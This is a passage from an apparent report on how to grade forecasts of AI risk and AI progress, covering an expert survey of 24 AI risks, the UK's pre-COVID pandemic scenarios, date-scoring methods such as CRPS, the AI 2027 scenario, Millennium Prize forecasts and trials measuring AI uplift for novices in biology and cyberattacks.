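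Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 experts per risk. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. The levels are exclusive categories, while the 24 risks are separate forecasts. These five had the highest average severity if organisations and governments carried on as usual:

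| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within this group means little, because only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, and competitive dynamics and false information fell out of the top five.

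Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, a probability they did not ask about. The figures alone are consistent with any value for that probability from 21.5% to 100%. It would be 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one.

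The figures imply that an average of at least 2.1 risks would turn catastrophic, however the risks are related, because eighteen have a chance of 10% or more and six have a chance of 5% or more. The chance that none turns catastrophic by September 2030 would be about 11% at most if the risks were independent, but up to 78.5% if they tend to occur together. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be much weaker evidence against the panel than the number of forecasts suggests.

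Overlap between risk categories makes the count harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If such a weapon killed more than a million people, the panel's Brier scores for the two risks would total 1.24 with the event counted under both, and 0.67 with it counted only under weapons. A forecaster who had given both risks a high probability would get credit twice for foreseeing one event. If a race between developers had contributed, the event could also count under competitive dynamics.

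The researchers also acknowledge that their groupings may hide important distinctions. For example, "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national autonomous weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Finer categories would have made an already long survey unmanageable. They add that some catastrophes may not fit any of the 24 categories, and the list had no "something else" option.

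They had similar doubts about using one severity scale for everything. Permanent authoritarian rule counts as catastrophic, the same level as a million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Small changes to these definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

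Some of the panel's judgements should be checkable in 2030. Investigators could establish whether AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks had killed more than a million people, provided they could trace the deaths to AI. Financial losses from AI-enabled fraud are also measurable in principle. Judgements about competitive dynamics are much harder to check, because someone would have to show that a developer would not have released a harmful system without pressure from rivals. It would also be impossible to confirm by 2030 that an authoritarian government had become permanent.

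The predicted benefit of mitigation can't be checked directly, because at most one of the two scenarios will happen. The scenario descriptions were also so brief that people may disagree about which one did. Experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, but they see responsibility as largely a question of values.

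### Did the UK prepare for the wrong disease?

The UK's experience before COVID-19 shows how hard it can be to say which attribute of a risk assessment failed. The government kept a classified assessment of national emergencies and published a shorter register for the public. Officials treated pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases" as separate hazards, and wrote a "reasonable worst case scenario" for each, meaning a severe but plausible version to plan for. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* compares the deaths they assumed:

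| Year of assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In a 2018 briefing for a new health secretary, officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 14% over five years, because there had been three in the 20th century. For emerging diseases, the 2016 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), argued for a five-year likelihood between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. That range corresponded to a score of 3, but the summary at the top of the document gave a 4. One-page summaries from the Cabinet Office (2024), which coordinated the assessment, rated confidence in the influenza assessment as high and confidence in the emerging disease assessment as low.

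The UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. By the government's own definitions, its list of risks included this type of harm, because COVID-19 was a new infectious disease other than influenza. Officials had based their emerging disease scenario on SARS, another coronavirus. The 2019 version of that scenario, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, specified an airborne disease.

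The 2019 scenario's figure of 200 deaths was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, but the UK had 235,000 Covid-19 deaths despite lockdowns and vaccines. Officials had, however, expected a disaster of roughly this size from influenza, for which the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths.

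The likelihood is the hardest part to judge. One pandemic doesn't show that a probability of 1 in 20 was wrong, and it isn't clear that this was the probability of a pandemic, because officials had attached it to a scenario with at most 1,000 deaths. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) acknowledges that using one scenario for a group of risks "can mask cumulative risk". For example, foot-and-mouth disease might be unlikely, while an outbreak of some exotic animal disease is much more likely.

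The missing forecast is easier to see when disease and scale are separate:

| | Contained outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | No separate scenario | 820,000 deaths; about 3% a year |
| Another new disease | 200 deaths; between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years | No reasonable worst case scenario |

COVID-19 belongs in the bottom right cell. The 2016 assessment mentioned a rarer possibility modelled on the Black Death, but influenza remained the only pandemic in the reasonable worst case scenarios. The Inquiry called the absence of a scenario for another kind of pandemic a "fundamental error". It rejected the defence that COVID-19 had been unforeseeable, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks.

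In their defence, officials intended the scenarios for planning, not as predictions. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources. But a worst case still implies that anything much worse is implausible, and 200 deaths was a very poor guide to how many deaths were plausible. Dame Deirdre Hine had warned in 2010, after reviewing the response to swine flu, that people might mistake such scenarios for predictions.

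Scoring forecasts by how far they match the outcome down a tree of categories isn't neutral either, because the scores depend on the order of the levels. Suppose the levels are human disease, then influenza or another disease, then scale, and matching stops at the first mismatch. "SARS-like outbreak" matches COVID-19 on two of the three levels, and "influenza pandemic" matches on one. Putting scale before the type of disease reverses the scores. The better order depends on the decision being made. Scale probably matters more for planning hospital capacity, but the type of disease matters more for choosing drugs. The government's plan to stockpile enough antivirals for half the population was of little use against a coronavirus.

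The forecast seems to have got the type of disease right but its size badly wrong, because officials assumed each type of disease could occur at only one scale. An AI risk assessment could repeat the mistake by treating cyberattacks only as a source of financial loss and engineered viruses as the only route to mass death. The Delphi study avoided this by asking how likely each risk was at every severity level.

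## How wrong is a forecast that misses the date?

The answer depends partly on how the forecaster stated the date. A deadline forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain time, such as the end of 2027. A distribution over dates spreads the probability across the years when the event might happen. A forecast of pace describes a path, such as a test score rising from 72% to 85% in three months, so readers can start checking it before the path ends.

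The Metaculus forecasting question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked for a probability distribution over dates. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Before AI had solved any of them, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 and a 7.3% chance after January 2070. A distribution like this implies a probability for every deadline, so it gives readers much more information than a forecast for a single deadline. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance by the end of 2027 may expect it in 2028 or never. If the event doesn't happen by the deadline, the forecast gets the same score whether the event comes a day late or 30 years late.

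### The double penalty

Suppose a forecaster says that an event will happen in 2028, and it happens in 2027. Anyone checking the forecast year by year will count a miss for 2027 and a false alarm for 2028, which is called the double penalty. A forecaster who said the event would never happen has only the miss, and so scores better despite making a worse forecast.

The space scientist Mathew Owens demonstrated the problem with the solar wind, the stream of particles that flows from the Sun. Owens (2018), in *Time-Window Approaches to Space-Weather Forecast Metrics*, took a period of about four weeks in which the wind sped up three times. An illustrative forecast included all three bursts, at about the right strength and length, but one or two days off. Owens compared it with a flat line at the period's average speed:

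| | Forecast with three mistimed bursts | Flat line at the average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 114 km/s | 99 km/s |
| Hours of fast wind missed | 124 | 192 |
| False alarms, in hours | 109 | 0 |
| Total wrong hours, out of 655 | 233 | 192 |

The flat line scores best on both measures, although it would be useless for almost any practical purpose. Owens adds that tuning a forecasting system to minimise such errors may push it towards flat, cautious predictions. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be predicting every year that nothing unusual will happen.

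One remedy is to count a forecast as correct if the event falls within a window around the stated date. Owens recommends comparing forecasts and observations over windows of several lengths, which shows the timescale at which a forecast becomes useful. The 2028 forecast is wrong if the windows are single years but correct if 2027 and 2028 share a window. Scorers should choose the windows in advance, because a wide enough window will make almost any forecast correct. This method also doesn't distinguish early events from late ones. An early event leaves less time between the warning and the event. The scoring for EMBERS treated this interval, called lead time, separately.

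### Measuring the distance in years

For a distribution over dates, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids the need for windows. In whole years it is

CRPS = Σ (Fₖ − yₖ)²

where Fₖ is the probability that the event will have happened by the end of year k, and yₖ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. Each term is the Brier score of a deadline forecast, so the CRPS scores every deadline at once. Here is an invented forecast for an event that happens in 2027:

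| Year | Probability for that year | Probability by the end of the year | Happened by then? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| 2028 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.60 |

With exact dates, an integral over time replaces the sum, and the score is still in years. A forecaster who is certain of one date scores the distance from that date to the event, so certainty of 2028 scores 1 and certainty of 2030 scores 3. A forecaster who rules out the event before 2031 scores 4 by the end of 2030, so "never" no longer scores better than a near miss. The forecast in the table scores better than certainty of 2028, its most likely year, because it gave some probability to an earlier date.

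The log score depends only on the 0.2 that the forecaster gave to 2027, not on how far the rest of the probability was from that year. It is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the forecaster had moved all the probability for 2028 and 2029 to 2030, the log score would still be 1.61, but the CRPS would rise from 0.60 to 1.48. The CRPS usually seems the better choice for dates, since a plan made for 2028 is more useful in 2027 than a plan made for 2030.

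The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats early and late events alike, which is its main weakness. A developer that prepares safeguards for 2028 loses little if a dangerous capability arrives in 2029, but may be defenceless if it arrives in 2027. A weighted CRPS can reflect this difference by giving larger weights to earlier deadlines.

### Events that have not happened yet

Many forecasts of AI progress are about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date by which AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. Nobody can yet say how many years too early or too late that date is.

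Statisticians call such outcomes censored, meaning we know only that the date lies after the day of grading. A grader can still score the forecast. For the CRPS, the grader adds up only the years that have ended. If the event in the table had not happened by the end of 2027, the forecast would have scored 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10, so far. For the log score, the grader uses the 70% probability of the event not happening by then and gets −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Both methods remain proper if the grading date doesn't depend on what has happened.

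Leaving out the unfinished cases causes a serious bias. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 different milestones the distribution in the table, with 2028 as the most likely year, and is perfectly calibrated. Someone who grades only the milestones that AI has already reached will find this:

| Graded at the end of | Milestones reached | Before 2028 | In 2028 | After 2028 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
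| 2026 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 years early |
| 2027 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 years early |
| 2028 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 years early |
| 2029 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0.2 years early |
| 2030 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | None |

Even if a forecaster's predictions are perfect, every milestone that AI has reached by the end of 2027 could have come earlier than its most likely date. That would look like overwhelming evidence that progress is faster than the forecaster expected, but the late milestones are missing only because they haven't happened yet.

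This bias affects some of the best-known evidence that experts underestimate AI. The virology test result came years earlier than experts forecast, so their error was visible by 2025, but an error about a capability that arrives five years late won't be visible until the 2030s. The experts did misjudge that test, but a single early result can't show that their dates for other capabilities are also too late. A fair check would list every milestone for which the experts gave a date, including the ones AI hasn't reached, and score them all on the same day.

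### When a small miss in level is a large miss in time

Forecasts of test scores bring another complication, because their errors can be measured in points or in years. To convert a small error from one to the other, divide it by the speed at which the forecaster expected the score to rise:

error in years ≈ error in points ÷ expected points per year

When the expected rise is slow, a forecast that misses the score by a few percentage points can miss the date by several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* has an example. In late 2025, LEAP participants predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about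 five years early.

The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The experts' forecast rises by 19 percentage points over four years, or just under five a year, and each problem is worth 6.7 points. One more or one fewer correct answer would therefore move AI about 1.4 years along the forecast. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but "five years early" sounds more exact than a test this small allows. The early-grading bias also applies, because in 2025 a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low but not too high.

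When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast can be far off in level but only slightly off in time. If the quantity doubles every d years and the forecast is too low by a factor of r, the forecast is behind by d × log₂ r years. With a doubling time of six months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of four is one year behind. A forecaster can make the same mistake look large or small by choosing whether to report the error in level or in time, so it is best to report both.

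### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, when AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans. In early 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives the results as pace multipliers, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

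One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix problems in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is 88% of the predicted level, but only 19% of the predicted rise. The best score was only 81% at the end of the year, so the prediction was more than six months too early. Forecasters in a separate survey also predicted too high a score, 88%, for the end of 2025.

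Some other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, and most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions held up, such as AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. AI sped up AI research less than predicted. The group now thinks this is mainly because it overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, so the forecast was wrong about conditions when it was written as well as about the future.

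The group's headline figure was about 65% of the predicted pace. It combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the group wanted to give that subject less weight because it considers AI's capabilities a better guide to overall progress. This reason is sensible. A critic could still suspect any group that chooses its weights after seeing the results, but this group chose the less flattering figure.

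The result for coding time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project used horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR at an 80% success rate. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the trajectory on a graph the group had shared, which contained an error. The graph seems the fairer basis for judging the published forecast because readers relied on it, though the 1.04 figure is better evidence about the underlying model.

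These choices make a difference when people use a multiplier to revise later dates. If the pace stays constant, an event that the scenario places m months after publication will really take m divided by the multiplier. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication and the end of 2027 is 33 months after it, which gives:

| Basis | Pace | An event at the start of 2027 moves to | An event at the end of 2027 moves to |
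|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Time horizon, central trajectory | 1.04 | December 2026 | November 2027 |

The first row matches the AI Futures Project's own calculation, in which the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then changed these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. A constant pace is a strong assumption for a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

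Multipliers are also unstable over short periods. *AI 2027* had a leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI had reached it by October. Counting from April, the milestone took six months instead of two, a pace of 0.33. Counting from January, it took nine months instead of five, a pace of 0.56. The delay is four months either way, so reporting it next to the multiplier is clearer.

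A later grading, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. These results are compatible with the earlier grading, although they sound like the opposite conclusion. The two gradings cover different periods, and even where they overlap, they measure progress against different forecasts. Progress at 65% of a very fast scenario's pace can still be twice as fast as a cautious forecaster expected.

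Todd judges that the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. That means progress ran at between 0.33 and 1 times the predicted pace. A year's delay is fairly harmless in a six-month forecast, but at 0.33 times the predicted pace, a five-year forecast would come true ten years late. In October, Todd also graded some of his own predictions for the end of 2026 and found them too slow. A prediction is safe to grade early if the score has already passed the predicted level, but a score still below that level in October may pass it by December.

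### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

The newest test of forecasts about dates comes from mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered this round between 18 August and 15 September 2025. At that time mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, without AI.

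| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 45% or more |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65% or more |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% or more |

AI solved the first of the remaining problems within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). They proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the result.

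On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof by working with Claude, the company's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no traditional written paper. The next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had verified every step.

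Judged by the dates of the proofs, the median expert's forecasts were poor. Their Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 deadline, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. If we treat the three medians as one person's forecast and join them with straight lines, the CRPS up to the end of 2040 is about seven years. Someone who had ruled out a solution before 2041 would have scored about 14 years. The Riemann proof doesn't change any of these scores, because the question required only one solution and the Navier-Stokes proof came first.

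The Navier-Stokes proof favours the experts who gave 20% for 2027 over those who gave 3% by nearly seven to one. It also counts against some of the reasons given for low forecasts. Many experts with low forecasts argued that large language models could not produce the deep new ideas these problems required, and several said that AI would need entirely new architectures. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and the world would see it within "the next year or year and a half". His timing was off by about two months, although OpenAI was the first to solve one.

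The official score may be quite different, because the question depends on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Without a credible report, the answer is "no". Under the institute's prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Many experts with low forecasts thought these rules made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, however good AI became.

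Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP study, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify in time. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the median expert's figure, and for 2040 he gave 80%. The table adds up the Brier scores over the three deadlines for different official dates:

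| Date that counts | Answers for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof, September 2026 | Yes, yes, yes | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| Prize conditions met after two years, late 2028 | No, yes, yes | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Prize conditions met after seven years, 2033 | No, no, yes | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The institute took about seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem that mathematicians had solved before 2026. The median expert gave low probabilities to the institute meeting two deadlines. If recognition takes that long again, the institute will miss both, and the median expert will get a very good score.

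The question may not require a prize, since its wording asks only for credible reports from the institute that a solution has been found. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) cautiously described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance", but added that rigorous human understanding was still to come. A grader could reasonably accept this as the required report, and the answer would then be "yes" for all three deadlines.

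The date of the proof is a better basis than the date of the prize for judging what experts understood about AI, because the prize also depends on journals, committees and the time mathematicians need to understand 17 million lines of code. But some forecasters were answering the question about the institute, so it would be unfair to treat every low number as a mistake about AI. Mayland's 2% would be an excellent forecast of the prize, even though it would be a terrible forecast of the proof. Asking for both dates would have shown which experts doubted AI and which gave low numbers because of the prize rules.

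## How wrong is a forecast that misjudges the size of an effect?

Many forecasts of AI risk depend on an estimate of uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. A forecaster can state uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the same forecast can be clearly wrong by one measure but defensible by the other. Active Site's laboratory trial is a good test case because forecasters recorded their predictions before they knew the results.

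In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

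The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did, compared with four of the 77 with AI. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

### Levels, differences and ratios

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages. The differences and ratios below follow from the median answers:

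| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The superforecasters were closest on both levels. Their figure for the group without AI was nearly right, but their figure for the group with AI was three times too high. The virologists' levels were the worst, at more than four times the observed rate without AI and nearly eight times with it. Yet the ratio between their two figures was the closest to the observed one, because they thought novices would do well with or without AI. (The ratio of two medians needn't equal the median of individual ratios, so this doesn't prove that the typical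 virologist judged the ratio best.)

The best measure depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the tasks. The median forecast implies that AI raises the number who succeed from 120 to 270, a ratio of 2.25. If that ratio had been exactly right but only 66 (6.6%) had succeeded without AI, about 148 would have succeeded with it, so AI would have added roughly 80 successes instead of 150. A company deciding whether to restrict a model should care most about the added successes, since a restriction could prevent them. The ratio matters more to someone who wants to multiply an existing estimate of risk by it.

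After the trial, the forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk only slightly. The median estimate among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's result fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small revision is reasonable because novices' laboratory skill is one of many things that affect the risk.

Their answers about future trials are harder to interpret. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% when they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but 0.7% for an imagined repeat of the trial in which 25% did. In that repeat only 5% succeeded without AI, so the uplift was fivefold instead of 2.25-fold. The forecasters may have paid more attention to this ratio than to the AI group's success rate, though comparing medians from different questions can't establish this.

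### What can nine successes show?

As a forecast of the trial's result, 27% was wrong by about 22 percentage points, and statistical uncertainty doesn't change that. But most people who cite the trial want to know how much AI helps novices in general, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The ranges below show which underlying values are reasonably compatible with the results. Hong and colleagues calculated the range for the ratio, and the others follow from the counts by standard methods.

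| Measure | Observed | 95% interval | Median forecast | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% | 27% | No |
| Difference | −1.4 points | −10 to +7 points | +15 points | No |
| Ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.25 | Yes |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against an uplift of 15 points. If the true success rates had been 12% without AI and 27% with it, there would have been a 9% chance of five or fewer successes without AI, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of four or fewer with it. The trial can't rule out that AI doubles the success rate, because doubling a low rate adds few points (a rise from 4% to 8% adds only four).

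The ratio is also much more sensitive to luck than the difference. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, it would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, reversing its direction, while the difference would have moved only from −1.4 to +1.2 points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The researchers had made the same mistake as the forecasters. They sized the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect if success rates were 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.) The median forecast implies odds 2.7 times as high with AI, so the trial could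 easily have missed a relative effect of that size.

Hong and colleagues combined data from all the trial's five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 69% against 55%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the registered outcome, but it uses far more of the data. The forecasters were probably right that AI helped but wrong about how much.

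### Uplift at what?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different number. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using AI, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

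The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because Zhang and colleagues call its 95% range, 2.63 to 6.87, an odds-ratio interval. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a plain ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of 12 points. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the plain ratio, and the gap can be wide when success is common. In the Active Site task where success rates were 55% and 69%, the plain ratio is 1.25 and the odds ratio is about 1.8. Forecasters and graders need to use the same measure.

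Results also varied greatly within the study. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% without AI to 27.7% with it. On the longest virology problem, the average was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI added little there because they had given every participant the most important research paper.

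*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants and in what counted as success. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while the main result of the Active Site trial required success at three tasks. Suppose three equally hard, independent tasks each have a 50% success rate, and AI raises it to 65%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, almost exactly what the median forecaster predicted. So a forecast of a large uplift over the whole sequence may assume only a moderate uplift at each step.

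The Forecasting Research Institute had asked specifically about completing the core tasks, so the computer-based results don't make those forecasts any less wrong. A vaguer prediction that AI would give novices "substantial uplift in biology" could count as right under one study and wrong under the other.

Newer studies measure "uplift" in more ways. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for technically trained participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the estimates of uplift for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with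 AI, but this figure wasn't significant either. It also leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished.

Two other results use different comparisons or outcomes:

- In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all the participants had AI. Those with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with an older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older AI and not over working without AI.
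- The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology experiment, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a feasible plan is only part of carrying one out.

A forecast of uplift should also name the AI systems it covers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with AI. The mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find more uplift. If 27% of novices succeed with a later generation of models, the original forecast will have been wrong partly about timing.

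Most of the forecasters don't expect this soon. After learning the results, they gave median forecasts for the AI group of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 estimates ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only five successes (6.5%) would fall within that range. The range measures how closely the forecasters agreed, and each of them may have been much less certain than it suggests. Even so, they seem to have moved very close to the result of one small trial of models that are now out of date.

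Forecasting a trial's result also differs from forecasting the effect of AI in the world. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, explains that such trials measure a model's abilities together with people's skill at using it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help. More practised users might gain more, but the researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to set up.

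### Errors in orders of magnitude

Unlike a success rate, which can't go above 100%, the death toll of a disaster can be anything from zero to many millions. On such a wide scale, measuring error as the difference between the forecast and the actual number can mislead. Before COVID-19, the UK's planning scenarios put deaths at 200 for an emerging disease and 820,000 for pandemic influenza. Treated as forecasts of the roughly 235,000 COVID-19 deaths, the first is too low by 234,800 and the second is too high by 585,000. The first is therefore the better forecast by this measure, although it would have been a disastrous basis for planning hospital capacity.

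The usual remedy is to measure the error as

log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome)

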